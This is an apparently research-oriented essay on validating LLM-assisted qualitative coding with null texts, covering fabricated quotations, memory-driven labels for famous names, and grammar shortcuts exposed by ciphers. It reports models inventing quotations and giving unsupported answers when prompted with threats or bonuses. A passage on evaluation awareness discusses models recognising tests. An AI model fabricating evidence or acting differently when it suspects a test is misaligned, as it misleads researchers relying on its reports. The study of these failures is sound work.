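Paraphrases cause the opposite problem, because a character search can miss a passage the model has reworded. They can be common even when researchers want excerpts. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), 27% of the excerpts from a version of GPT-4o with an added knowledge base were interpretive summaries rather than direct quotations. *Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification* (2026) handles this by searching for the string, then for a transcript segment with an embedding similarity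 of at least 0.80, and leaving unclear cases to human coders. The embedding search is a good way to find the passage the model may have worked from, but the team should class a confirmed paraphrase as altered, since the participant didn't say those words.

Whether a cited example counts as altered or absent depends partly on the definition. *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (van den Berkmortel, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5 produced a Dutch sentence about wanting to keep other care going. The sentence wasn't in the articles, and van den Berkmortel counts it as a hallucination. But a real sentence differs from it only in the first few words, and the two score 0.89, so the scheme above would class GPT-5's sentence as altered. Fabrication rates are therefore hard to compare between studies that use different definitions.

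When a model is given a translation, a search can confirm only that a quotation is in the translation. For example, *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses* (Pechilis, Getahun and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o English translations of interviews with 17 Ugandan women who spoke Luganda, Runyankore and other local languages. If the model translates the interviews itself, the team should ask for each quotation in the original language with the translation beside it, then search the interviews for the original.

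### Whether the passage shows the feature

A genuine quotation can still be poor evidence. Van den Berkmortel found that both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro applied the code "Nurses are (emotionally) exhausted" to a hospital spokesperson's remark that processing the paperwork would be all hands on deck. The remark was about administration and didn't mention nurses.

A coder should therefore judge each passage separately, using only the passage and the written definition of the feature. The coder shouldn't know whether the passage came from a null text or see the model's description, because the description suggests what to find. The team can mix the passages from both sets and have a second coder judge them independently.

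The coder should see the passage in the transcript, preferably with the participant's whole speaking turn. If an office worker says, "I'd be scared if I were twenty-five," the model can accurately quote "I'd be scared," even though the full sentence makes clear that she isn't scared.

Sometimes even a whole turn isn't enough context. *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (Turner, 2026) describes a student who complained that a simulated patient encounter had ended too early. Her next turn was, "I was just explaining that he was having a heart attack, right?" On its own, this doesn't show that the encounter ended too early, but human coders who had read the preceding turn recognised the complaint. So the coder should be able to answer "can't tell", and someone else can then read the surrounding turns.

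The team should check that a quotation is in the text before judging whether it supports the feature, because invented quotations tend to express the feature very well. A coder who saw only "I don't know how long they'll still need me" would probably accept it as evidence of fear of losing work. If a quotation has been altered, the coder should judge the participant's original words.

Even if a quoted passage is in the text and shows the fear, the model may not have based its description on it, since models can quote misaligned sentence pairs as readily as aligned ones.

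### The 198 quotations

The table gives the invented team's results.

| | Gardening transcripts | Relevant transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of the fear | 20 | 46 |
| Quotations | 60 | 138 |
| Verbatim and shows the fear | 0 | 110 |
| Verbatim but doesn't show the fear | 33 | 14 |
| Not verbatim | 27 (all absent) | 14 |

The search alone makes the gardening reports look better than they are, because 55% of their quotations are genuine. If the team discarded every report with no verbatim quotation, at least 11 of the 20 false reports would remain, and possibly all of them, because each report has three quotations and the 33 genuine ones must come from at least 11 reports.

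If the team instead requires at least one verbatim passage that shows the fear, it excludes every false report. The 110 supporting passages must come from at least 37 reports, so between 37 and 46 of the model's 46 hits still count. To apply this rule, a coder has to read 157 verbatim passages, which is much less work than reading 100 transcripts.

This rule could also help the team decide which of the model's 452 positive reports on the 1,000 real interviews to believe. If the quotations followed the same pattern as in the test, a coder would read about 840 verbatim passages, reject all 360 false reports and keep between 74 and 92 of the 92 correct ones. But the coder would probably accept some false reports, because office workers who aren't afraid say more ambiguous things about their jobs than gardeners do.

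If a quotation the model cites from a null text isn't in that text, the model made it up. If the quotation is there but doesn't show the feature, the model wrongly counted it as an example, as with the remark about the robot mower. If it does show the feature, the text wasn't null.

If the third explanation is correct, the check has found a mistake in the team's own choice of texts. Suppose the model quoted two gardeners who did say that AI might cost them their jobs, and both original coders had missed it. The team would remove those two transcripts, and the false-report rate would fall from 20 of 50 (40%) to 18 of 48 (37.5%). But the model's quotations come only from transcripts in which it reported the fear. The coders could also have missed a remark in the other 30, and the model would then have received credit for wrongly abstaining. The team should therefore have someone reread a random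 sample of those 30.

### Fabricated quotations in published studies

In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (2025), Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues at Bond University tested Microsoft Copilot on five health-related datasets that other researchers had already analysed and published. In September 2024, they uploaded each dataset, some more than 150 pages long, with a single prompt asking for a complete thematic analysis with quotations. They then searched the data for each quotation as a whole, in runs of three words and by keyword, and classed it as fabricated if they found nothing similar.

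On average, 57.5% of Copilot's quotations were fabricated, 6.5% were modified and 36.0% were correct. The average conceals a wide range, with a standard deviation of 44.5 percentage points for the fabricated share. The paper's mean counts imply 58 quotations in total, of which 33 were fabricated. All 14 quotations from one dataset were accurate, so in the other four datasets 33 of 44, or 75%, were fabricated. (Jowsey and colleagues published a correction in November 2025, which anyone who reuses these figures should check.)

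They also checked the human researchers' articles and could verify only 79.1% of the quotations on average. They classed 14.8% as potentially fabricated, but one team had released only 15 of its 54 interviews, so many of its quotations may have come from the other 39. A failed search shows that a quotation is absent from the source only if the search covered all the text the coder or model had.

De Paoli blames the design of the Copilot test. He repeated the analysis on one of the five datasets, from which Copilot had given eight quotations, seven fabricated and one modified. In December 2025, he sent GPT-4o one interview at a time with a much simpler prompt and obtained 273 quotations. He checked 21 and found them all in the interviews, although four had words missing, like the one about childcare. With such a small sample, the true fabrication rate could still be as high as 13%. De Paoli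 changed both the model and the procedure, so the comparison can't separate their effects. But GPT-4o was no longer a new model by then, which is some reason to credit the procedure.

Other evidence on models of that generation is less encouraging. *What can we learn from running qualitative analysis 129 times* summarises 2025 workshops in which researchers ran the same prompts repeatedly on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-20b. All four models fabricated quotations or attributed them to the wrong person, and none consistently supplied relevant ones. Participants felt that validating the analysis properly was more work than doing it from scratch. The summary gives no error rates, so it can't be compared with the Bond University figures. Asking for exact words doesn't always prevent fabrication. In *Prompts, Pearls, Imperfections*, the researchers asked the much older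 GPT-3.5 for "example verbatim quotes", and van den Berkmortel cites the study as a case of fabricated quotations.

The best results come from newer models under stricter instructions. *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (Hill, Dahil and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 test of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT, a prompting framework for ChatGPT, on the transcript of a two-hour focus group, about 12,000 words long. The models had to give a verbatim quotation and a segment number for each code, and a researcher checked every quotation by hand. Only 1.2% of the quotations were absent from the transcript or failed to support the code. A broader error rate, which also counted partial matches and quotations from the researchers who ran the group, was high enough that Hill and colleagues still recommend human verification.

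The 1.2% figure comes from one transcript, and the models chose their own codes, which let them pick ones the text supported. A null-text request names a feature for which there is no evidence to quote, so a model with a low fabrication rate in ordinary coding may have a much higher one on null texts.

### Copying quotations automatically

Software can make fabricated quotations impossible. The simplest method is to have the model give only the numbers of the relevant turns, and let a script copy those turns from the transcript. Another is to restrict the model while it writes a quotation, so that each word has to continue some passage in the source. With either method, every quotation is verbatim, and nobody has to search for it. (The second method can still cut a quotation off in a misleading place, as with "I'd be scared".)

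These methods don't ensure that the passage shows the feature. In one part of Turner's study of GPT-4o, which ran from February to July 2025, a script sent the model one excerpt from a student focus group and one code at a time, and asked whether the code applied. GPT-4o couldn't fabricate the excerpt, because the script supplied it. The model agreed with the human coders on 96% of 2,352 decisions, but most of those decisions were cases where the code plainly didn't apply. The human coders disagreed with 57 of the 151 decisions (38%) in which GPT-4o applied a code.

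Some disagreements were debatable. When the coders reread the excerpts GPT-4o had labelled "excitement", they agreed that many had an excited tone. GPT-4o also made clearer errors, such as treating a feature that a student had suggested as something the student had experienced. In a separate part of the study, GPT-4o created its own codes, and two human raters judged 58 of the 137 codes to be illogical or unsupported by the text.

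Automatic copying can also make false reports more convincing. In the invented case, it would replace the 27 absent quotations with real remarks by gardeners. A reader would then find all 60 quotations word for word in the transcripts, though none showed the fear. The model would still write the description in its own words, so it could put "anxiety about being replaced" beside a real sentence about a lawn mower. A team that uses such a system should still let the model answer that no turn shows the feature.

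## What a report from a null text does and does not prove

If the 50 gardening transcripts really are null, the invented model's 20 false reports prove that it can report a fear of losing work to AI when the fear isn't there, but not that the reports came from pretraining. The model may have a *specific prior*, here an expectation that people in interviews worry about AI, or it may have complied with the request. The transcripts may also not be null, since the definition of the feature may be loose enough to cover a remark about a robot mower, or the coders may have missed a mention of the fear.

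The table lists the explanations that each result leaves open. Several of these results can occur together.

| Result on the null texts | Explanations still open | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| The model abstains | It looked for the feature and found nothing; the text was too easy to reject; it rarely reports the feature in any text | Check the hit rate, then use closer null texts |
| It reports the feature and cites absent quotations | A specific prior, or compliance | Make the same request about an invented feature |
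| It reports the feature and cites genuine but irrelevant quotations | A loose definition, or a prior or compliance that led it to pick a passage afterwards | Tighten the definition and repeat the test |
| It cites a genuine quotation that shows the feature | The text wasn't null | Remove the text and reread some of the others |
| Its reports resemble those on relevant texts | A specific prior, or wording that the request suggests | Compare reports on different relevant texts |
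| Its reports differ from those on relevant texts | Compliance, a loose definition, a text that wasn't null, or a prior mixed with stray details | Trace the details back to the transcript |

Quoting a remark that isn't in the text doesn't quite rule out the other explanations. A model could misread a real remark and then make up a neater one as its evidence.

### Telling the explanations apart

Models often answer when they should abstain. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the right answer from the options for clinical questions. Even the better models chose "insufficient information" less than 40% of the time, and most models usually picked one of the wrong answers. "Insufficient information" wasn't a perfect fit, since a model might have had enough information to determine that the right answer was missing. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) defines a related failure, "unsupported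 commitment", in which a model gives a substantive answer despite showing signs that the question is unanswerable. A model can therefore give a false report even if it has, in some sense, registered that the text lacks the feature.

When a feature is loosely defined, the model cites something real in the text but reads too much into it. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) describes a model that looked for diagnoses in generated medical texts. A human annotator checked 300 of the texts and rejected 19 of the model's 51 positive verdicts. The annotator rejected 15 of the 18 verdicts that relied on symptoms alone, but only 4 of the other 33. A model reading an interview would make the same mistake if it treated poor sleep as a sign that the participant fears AI.

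A tighter definition may not be enough, because the model may misapply it. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) reports that a model repeatedly counted passages that discussed a criterion without using it, and that it also repeatedly ignored exclusions stated in the definition. A team whose definition excludes remarks about other people's fears should therefore check that the model leaves those remarks out.

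The last explanation, that the text wasn't null, becomes more likely as the null texts get closer to the relevant ones. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) examines a common shortcut for testing abstention. The shortcut is to assume that the five passages a search system retrieves for a question lack the answer if none of them was already marked as relevant. When a model judged the content of these supposedly insufficient sets, it found the answer in 28% of those from a weak search system and 72% of those from a strong one. A blind check by another model showed the same trend.

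Hand-checked texts are safer but not perfect. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026), annotators checked 250 passages that were supposed to be related to a scientific claim without settling it. They rejected 10.8%, including some that supported or refuted the claim. In *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026), about 18 of 104 apparent false positives were labels that the passage supported but the reference set lacked.

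The request can also cover errors or features that the coders did not look for. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reports a review of 25 apparent false alarms by models that checked answers for errors. In 22, the model had found a real error other than the one the experimenters had planted and labelled. None of the 25 was a confirmed false alarm.

A second model can help the team decide which transcripts to reread. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) found that two models agreed with each other against the human label in roughly 9% of examples. Human adjudicators accepted enough of these answers to raise the models' measured accuracy. But two models may share a prior about interviews, so their agreement justifies rereading a transcript but not overruling the coders.

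Rereading may show that nobody made a mistake. For example, a gardener might say that AI would have taken his old job by now and that he's glad he retired, and the written definition may not settle whether this counts. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore separates model errors from fixable faults in the definition, problems with the reference labels, and cases that need a new rule.

### Two explanations for the same rates

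The main objection to null-context probing is that a model may rely on its prior when a text doesn't mention the feature, yet rely on the text when it does. So even if the model's prior produced the false reports about gardeners, it doesn't follow that the prior also produced the reports about office workers.

The invented rates are compatible with either view. The model reported the fear in 92% of the relevant transcripts (H) and 40% of the gardening transcripts (F). Let *r* be the chance that it finds the fear by reading a relevant transcript. If it reads first and falls back on its prior only when it finds nothing, then

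H = *r* + (1 − *r*) F,

so *r* = (H − F) / (1 − F) = 0.52 / 0.60 ≈ 0.87.

Reading then accounts for about 43 of the 46 hits, and the prior for about 3. Now suppose the prior comes first, and the model reads the transcript only when its prior hasn't already produced a report. This gives

H = F + (1 − F) *r*,

which is the same equation in a different order, and *r* is again 0.87. But now the prior accounts for 20 of the hits and reading for 26. The two rates can't show which account is right, and both accounts simplify what a model does.

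### What models do with famous names

Wang and Song provide the most direct evidence that a model can fill gaps from memory without letting memory override the text. They chose 995 public figures with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages and wrote short texts about ordinary people with the same names. They also gave each text up to four control names: one with the figure's first name, one with the figure's surname, one that differed from the full name by one small edit, and an unrelated synthetic name matched on region and gender.

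The models had to label the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender using only what the text stated or clearly implied. They could also answer that a label couldn't be determined. Because the texts were otherwise identical, any consistent difference between a famous name and a synthetic one should come from what the model associates with the famous name. Across all their experiments, Wang and Song sent 121,594 distinct prompts to each of three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models recognised between 93% and 99% of the figures when asked about them directly.

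Some texts contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining, for instance by giving a famous person's name to a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Under the standard instruction, no model reported a label from pretraining over the one the text supported, even when the text only implied the facts by mentioning leaking pipes and a year of birth. With no failures across 995 figures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on each model's failure rate.

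Other texts left out all four attributes. One described Sheryl Crow only as someone who liked long walks and kept a small vegetable garden. GPT-5.6 Luna labelled her occupation as entertainment and explained that she "is identified as an entertainer", although the text didn't say so. Across such texts, the model gave the remembered occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for famous names than for synthetic ones. The differences for age and country were 14.9 and 6.8 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained on these three attributes every time.

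GPT-5.6 Luna gave 359 of these unsupported labels for famous names, and 354 of them (98.6%) were true of the namesake. Sharing only a first name or a surname with a famous person had no effect, and a near-identical name had an effect of about one percentage point. This is good evidence of memory for particular people. Wang and Song also report that the effect on occupation disappeared for figures the model hadn't recognised, but there were only 14 such figures. If the model had filled in their occupations at the usual rate, there would still have been about a 7% chance of seeing none.

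The effect was also larger for people who had drawn public attention for longer, at 30.7 points for the occupations of those with steady attention throughout the year and 7.3 points for those with a single month of it. The total number of page views made no clear difference. A model's prior about a common theme, which appears in thousands of its training texts, might be at least as strong as its memory of a pop star, but the study didn't test themes.

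### Threats, rewards and safeguards

Wang and Song then added a sentence to the instructions. In one version, they warned that experts would check the labels and that "annotators with low accuracy are removed from the project". In another, they promised a bonus for every specific label. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna gave remembered labels for famous names minus how often it did so for synthetic names, in percentage points, when the text didn't indicate a label.

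| Instruction | Occupation | Age bracket | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Work as fast as possible | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Threat of removal | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| Bonus for specific labels | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |
| Reminder about namesakes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Name masked | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The threat raised the occupation figure by 8.7 points and the reward raised it by 12.4. Both increases replicated in 695 cases Wang and Song had set aside for confirmation. The threat's effect is more worrying, because a researcher might use such a sentence to encourage careful work. If the model takes "accuracy" to mean being right about the person, supplying a remembered fact is a sensible response. The other two models hardly changed, and remembered labels stayed at or below 0.1% for all three models when the text contradicted those labels.

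These results also suggest that compliance and a specific prior can combine to produce an answer. The model received the same threat with famous and synthetic names, so pressure to answer can't alone explain why the gap between them widened. The pressure probably made the model more prone to answer, and the model drew an answer from memory when the name was famous.

Two safeguards eliminated the effect. One reminded the model that the person might share a public figure's name but wasn't that figure, and the other replaced the name with a neutral marker. The reminder's success is more informative, because replacing the name made the famous-name and synthetic-name prompts identical and so was bound to remove the difference between them.

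When a text indicated gender through pronouns, the reminder lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7% and raised its rate of wrong abstentions from 8.0% to 11.2%. Masking the name raised all three models' accuracy on gender to 100%, because the pronouns were then the only clue. But masking requires software that reliably finds names, and it's no use when a study is about who the people are.

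The invented team can't copy these safeguards directly, because a prior about office workers doesn't depend on anyone's name. Masking every mention of office work would also remove some of the evidence of fear. The team could more easily try a reminder that participants may not share common worries, but it would have to check that the reminder doesn't lower the hit rate.

### How far the objection goes

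The famous-names study found an example of the problem this objection describes. Under the same instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna filled some gaps from memory but always followed the text where the two conflicted. So its unsupported labels would be weak evidence that its other labels came from memory.

Other models don't always follow the text, however. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier studies in which the text contradicted what a model had learned. In one, models kept the remembered answer in 47% of cases, and in another they followed the text in 96%. The paper attributes this difference to the quality of the evidence, since the first study only swapped names in existing passages, while the second used fluent new text.

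*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gave six open-weight models false statements about questions they had answered correctly without any text. The models switched to the false answer 75.4% of the time and kept the correct one about 18%. The prompt didn't tell them how to use the text, whereas Wang and Song clearly instructed their models to rely on it. The six models were also smaller, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and didn't reason before answering.

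Wang and Song's texts contradict the model's prior, for example by describing a pop star as a plumber, so the model's answer reveals which source it followed. In an interview about the fear of losing work, the participant's words and the model's prior both point towards fear, so a report of fear could come from either.

A relevant transcript can also lack some of what the model reports. For example, an office worker may say that AI keeps her awake without mentioning resignation or a wish to retrain. The model could correctly find the fear in her words and then add the other two from its prior. Its reports on null texts are therefore evidence of what it might add to a relevant text, even if they don't show why it noticed the fear.

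### The limits of a clean result

Even if the model had abstained on all 50 gardening transcripts, it might still report fear in an office worker who talks about AI calmly.

Qiu and colleagues give an extreme example of this gap. They trained small classifiers to decide whether evidence supported a scientific claim, refuted it or was insufficient. One classifier's only training examples of insufficient evidence were placeholder text. It recognised placeholders perfectly but recognised none of the 54 related passages that annotators had confirmed as insufficient. Training on unrelated passages raised the success rate to only 22%, and the classifier labelled 57% of the insufficient passages as supporting the claim.

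Those classifiers learned a shortcut from their training examples, but a team using a ready-made chat model doesn't train it this way. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, did well on the hard cases until Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned it on placeholders. So a model that passes an easy test may also pass a hard one, but the easy test can't establish that.

An off-the-shelf model can still abstain much less often when it has related text. Kochergin and Konovalov found that Qwen3-4B abstained on 99% of questions when it had no documents. When it had documents that a model judge had marked as lacking the answer, it answered 23% to 30% of the questions correctly, so it abstained on at most 77%. The judge was imperfect, so some of those documents may have contained the answer.

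The *MisleadQA* experiment also tested near misses, such as a true statement about California's minimum wage in 2016 when the question was about 2015. On questions they could answer without any text, the models switched to the near miss's answer 29.3% of the time on average. OLMo-2-13B raised this average by switching 72.8% of the time, while the other five models switched between 16% and 26% of the time.

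Recognising a near miss didn't always prevent the error. In a separate request, Wang, Chu and colleagues asked the models whether the statement applied to the question, and the models correctly rejected only 62.4% of the near misses. When a model had rejected a near miss, it still chose the misleading answer 20.3% of the time. The invented team therefore shouldn't assume that a model that can identify an interview as being about gardening will also ignore the interview when looking for fear.

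Telling the models to use only applicable text and otherwise abstain raised their abstention rate on near misses from 12.2% to 77.9%. They still gave the misleading answer in 15.1% of cases, and their accuracy with the right text fell from 98.7% to 91.3%.

A model that abstains on one kind of question may still draw on its pretraining to answer another. Gemini 3.8 Flash had abstained on every text that left out the occupation, age or country it was asked about. Wang and Song had it rate applicants for a leadership role from notes that mentioned only their hobbies, and told it to base the rating on the note alone. It still gave applicants with famous names 0.28 points more on a ten-point scale than applicants with neutral names, who averaged 1.08.

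GPT-5.6 Luna rated applicants with famous names 0.22 points higher, but the held-out cases didn't confirm this effect after correction for multiple tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no effect, but its average rating for applicants with neutral names was exactly 5.00, and a model that gives almost everyone the middle score can hardly rate those with famous names higher.

The models had no easy way to abstain when giving a rating, which may be why Gemini's associations affected its rating. For the same reason, a model that correctly answers "no fear" about a gardener could still rate her anxiety about AI 3 out of 10, so a team that wants to use ratings should test them on a null text.

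Wang and Song used null texts of only a sentence or two and ran each prompt once. Two models abstained every time, but that doesn't show how they would handle an hour of conversation, which has many more remarks to misread. The study also counted only labels that exactly matched the remembered ones, so it may have missed other effects of memory.

### Whether a null text looks like a test

A null text can be plainly unrelated to the question, such as an interview about tomatoes attached to a question about job insecurity. A model may treat the mismatch as a sign of a test and abstain more readily than it would in ordinary use.

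Models can recognise many tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave twelve models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which was which. The models rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of six open-weight models also differed between test prompts and real ones.

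Some of the clues that make models suspect a test resemble features of null texts. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes models that recognise artificial names and other made-up inputs as signs of a test. Li and colleagues also mention that Claude 3 Opus, during a retrieval task, suggested that someone had inserted part of the text "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". A two-sentence story about a choir, or an invented feature such as "Corvane unease", might arouse the same suspicion.

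It is much less clear that recognising a test changes a model's answers. Li and colleagues measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, not whether they acted on that recognition unprompted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. Neither finding shows how models respond to null texts.

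If recognizing a test does make a model more cautious, this weakens the evidence from an abstention more than the evidence from a false report. A model that suspected a test and still falsely reported a gardener's fear of AI would probably not have done better without the suspicion. Close null texts reduce the problem because they resemble what the team would send in normal use, such as an interview with an office worker who is not afraid of AI.

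### What the invented team can conclude

Whether the model reports the fear depends partly on the transcript, since it did so much more often for office workers than for gardeners. This comparison alone doesn't show that the model was responding to the fear in the text, because the topic changed as well. Most of the reports on relevant transcripts cited a real passage in which the participant voiced the fear. That makes it more plausible that the model read carefully, but a model that had inferred the fear from the topic could also have found those passages when asked for quotations. Null texts closer in topic to the relevant transcripts would help distinguish these explanations.

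The cause of the 20 false reports is less certain. None of their quotations showed the fear, so they give no reason to doubt that the transcripts were null. A loose definition could explain the quotations that were in the transcripts but irrelevant, though not those that weren't in the transcripts at all. The control with "Corvane unease" suggests a cause beyond compliance, but the team would have to repeat it with the plain yes/no question before applying its result here.

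The descriptions are worded largely generically, judging by the similarity scores and the blind matching. The model describes the gardeners in much the same way as the office workers, which can't be explained by fears the office workers may well share. The team shouldn't present the model's account of resignation or a wish to retrain as a finding about any participant unless that person's transcript supports it.

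The team can't use the unchecked counts. If the fear is as rare in the real interviews as the team supposed, most of the positive reports are false, and the corrected figure is too uncertain to replace the count. The team should count only the interviews in which a coder confirms that a passage shows the fear.

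## Follow-up tests that hide, break or contradict the text

A model can respond to a relevant text without analysing it. Suppose an office worker in the invented study mentions at the start of her interview that she is a copywriter. The model may then recall what copywriters tend to fear about AI and report that, whatever she says later about her own job. It would abstain on the gardening interviews, which contain nothing to prompt the recall. It would also describe copywriters and accountants differently, so its reports would vary with the transcript. Here the text is a *cue*, meaning that it determines which stored knowledge the model uses but isn't the evidence for the report.

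A null text can't reveal this because it lacks both the cue and the feature. The team needs versions of the relevant transcripts that keep the cue but remove the evidence, or vice versa.

### Recognising a language

The best-documented cue is a language the model recognises. Zhang and colleagues gave models sentences in an unnamed language, each with a translation, and asked about one feature of its grammar, such as whether numerals come before or after nouns. They took the correct answers from Grambank, a database in which linguists have coded the grammar of 2,467 languages. The main test had 4,084 questions about 22 features in 195 languages. They ran it on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B, and one commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They told the models to answer only from the sentences and to choose exactly one option, so the models couldn't abstain.

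The models could often identify a language even when its name was withheld. From 16 sentence pairs, Qwen3.6 could name 59% of the languages, Gemma 4 66% and GPT-5.6 Luna 80%. A model that recognises Estonian can recall that it has postpositions without looking for them in the sentences. In one answer, Qwen3.6 attributed its conclusion to the sentences it had received, but it also named Estonian and explained how Estonian expresses spatial relationships.

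Zhang and colleagues compared several conditions to separate recall from analysis. They call the known language of the translations the *pivot*, which was English unless they changed it.

| Condition | What the model receives | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | The language's name and no sentences | What the model can recall |
| Aligned pairs | Sentences with their translations | The starting point for the conditions below |
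| Aligned pairs with the name | The same pairs and the language's name | Whether the name adds anything to the text |
| Target text only | The sentences without translations | The value of the translations |
| Misaligned pairs | The same sentences and translations, wrongly paired | The value of matching each sentence with its meaning |
| Enciphered text | The pairs, with different letters in the unnamed language | What the model can do without recognising the language |
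| Changed pivot | Enciphered text with translations in a language other than English | The influence of the pivot's own grammar |
| Majority baseline | No model; always the commonest answer in Grambank | What a habit of giving the usual answer would score |

The majority baseline got 60.5% of the main questions right. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 82.6% from the name alone, and no set of sentences raised this by more than about a point. The sentences helped the open models more. 128 pairs raised Gemma 4's score by 5.9 points over the name alone, and Qwen3.6's by 5.6. The first 16 pairs provided most of this gain, and adding the language's name to the pairs didn't help.

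With up to 128 pairs, neither misaligning the pairs nor removing the translations changed the open models' accuracy by more than 0.6 points, although misalignment should badly confuse anyone working out an unfamiliar language from translations. In a sample of 1,000 answers from each model, between 79% and 92% quoted at least one sentence when the pairs were aligned, and between 80% and 94% did so when they weren't. Gemma 4 mentioned the mismatch in 3.5% of its answers and GPT-5.6 Luna in 0.2%. Qwen3.6 mentioned it in 33%, but was just as accurate as before.

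Such a quotation may not support the answer it comes with, as one of Gemma 4's responses shows. The question was whether Miskito, a language of Central America, marks plurals on its nouns. Gemma 4 translated *niks munia* as "issues", but the words came from a recipe that had ended up beside an unrelated English sentence. It then gave the right answer about plurals.

These results don't prove that the models ignored the sentences. A model that can read Hausa can see where Hausa puts its numerals without a translation, so it could analyse the text and still be unaffected by misaligned translations. Recognising languages by name can't explain all of the gain either, because the sentences added 7.1 points for languages that Gemma 4 couldn't name from 16 pairs and 5.3 points for those it could. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the text may have revealed a language's family or region. They had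 to make the languages unrecognisable to find out what the models could do without these clues.

### How the cipher works

*Rashid* (2026) gives each language an invented name and enciphers it with a simple substitution cipher, which swaps letters within the language's own alphabet. It reports that models couldn't undo the cipher even with step-by-step instructions. But a model may recognise a language that it can't decipher. Polish text would still contain *ą*, *ę* and *ł* in different places, and 87% of the Latin-script languages in the grammar study have a unique set of such characters. Under a cipher of this kind, Qwen3.6 named three to nine languages per run and said it recognised them by their accented letters.

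Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced letters and accents separately, drawing the replacements from a pool that all the languages shared. Under their rule, if *a* becomes *e*, then *á* becomes *è*. Suppose that *k* also becomes *t* and *v* becomes *m* (these two replacements are invented). The Czech word for coffee then changes like this:

k → t, á → è, v → m, a → e

so *káva* becomes *tème*. The new word appears wherever the old one did, which preserves word order, repetition and the pattern of endings. Vowels replace vowels and consonants replace consonants, so the text still looks like a language.

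The cipher worked on 127 of the 195 languages, all written in Latin script. Gemma 4 could no longer name any of them, Qwen3.6 named at most 0.8%, and GPT-5.6 Luna named 3% to 4%. The translations now affected the open models' accuracy. The table gives the accuracy lost with 128 pairs, in percentage points.

| Change to the pairs | Gemma 4, plain text | Gemma 4, enciphered | Qwen3.6, plain text | Qwen3.6, enciphered |
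|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations removed | 0.4 | 4.3 | −0.2 (a gain) | 3.5 |
| Pairs misaligned | 0.6 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 6.1 |

(The plain-text figures cover all 195 languages.)

The cipher also lowers accuracy in ways that a tester could mistake for lost recall. Fifteen of the 127 languages were ones that none of the three models could identify, so there was little to recall about them. Enciphering them still lowered accuracy by 8.1 points for Gemma 4 and 7.5 for Qwen3.6. On the other languages, accuracy fell by 15.2 and 14.5 points, so lost recall can account for only about half of that drop. The rest may occur because the cipher hides clues about a language's family, or because enciphered text is harder to process. This doesn't affect the enciphered columns in the table, because each compares one enciphered version with another.

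### The second shortcut

The changed pivots suggest that the models had not begun to work out the grammar once they couldn't recall it, although the table alone could give that impression. Using 128 enciphered pairs, Zhang and colleagues replaced the English translations with translations into 14 other languages, including Japanese, Welsh and Swahili. The text in the unnamed language stayed the same, so a model that was analysing it should have given much the same answers.

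Adding translations moved the answers towards the grammar of the pivot, the language of the translations. Japanese puts the verb last, and with Japanese translations Gemma 4 wrongly classified 74% of the languages that aren't verb-final as verb-final, compared with 15% without translations. Across all the pivots, translations increased how often Gemma 4 gave the pivot's value by 20 percentage points, and how often Qwen3.6 did by 14. They didn't make either model more likely to give the right value for the unnamed language. The shift towards the pivot was strongest for word order and much weaker for word endings.

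For example, "three months" in Hausa is *watanni uku*, literally "months three". Qwen3.6 was given the phrase in cipher, matched it with the English word by word from left to right, and wrongly concluded that the numeral came first.

Hiding the languages exposed this habit because a model that recognizes a language doesn't need it. If the model knows it is reading Hausa, it can recall where the numeral goes, whatever the English phrase looks like. Without that knowledge, it fell back on the pivot's grammar. This often gave the right answer when the pivot was English, which has the same value as the unnamed language on 62% of the questions. Misalignment probably hurt because it disrupted this word-by-word matching. A tester who had used only the cipher and the misaligned pairs would have mistaken this reliance on the pivot for evidence that the model was working out the grammar from the text.

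### Comparison with the usual answer

Zhang and colleagues also tried languages that the models didn't know, which made a cipher unnecessary. They took the 24 languages that none of the three models could identify and asked the open models about every feature Grambank codes for them, 3,775 questions in total.

Neither model beat the majority baseline of 74.8% with any number of sentence pairs. On the 952 questions where the usual answer was wrong, adding 16 pairs to the name lowered Gemma 4's score from 41.0% to 36.7% and Qwen3.6's from 46.6% to 35.5%. More pairs didn't bring either model clearly above its score with the name alone.

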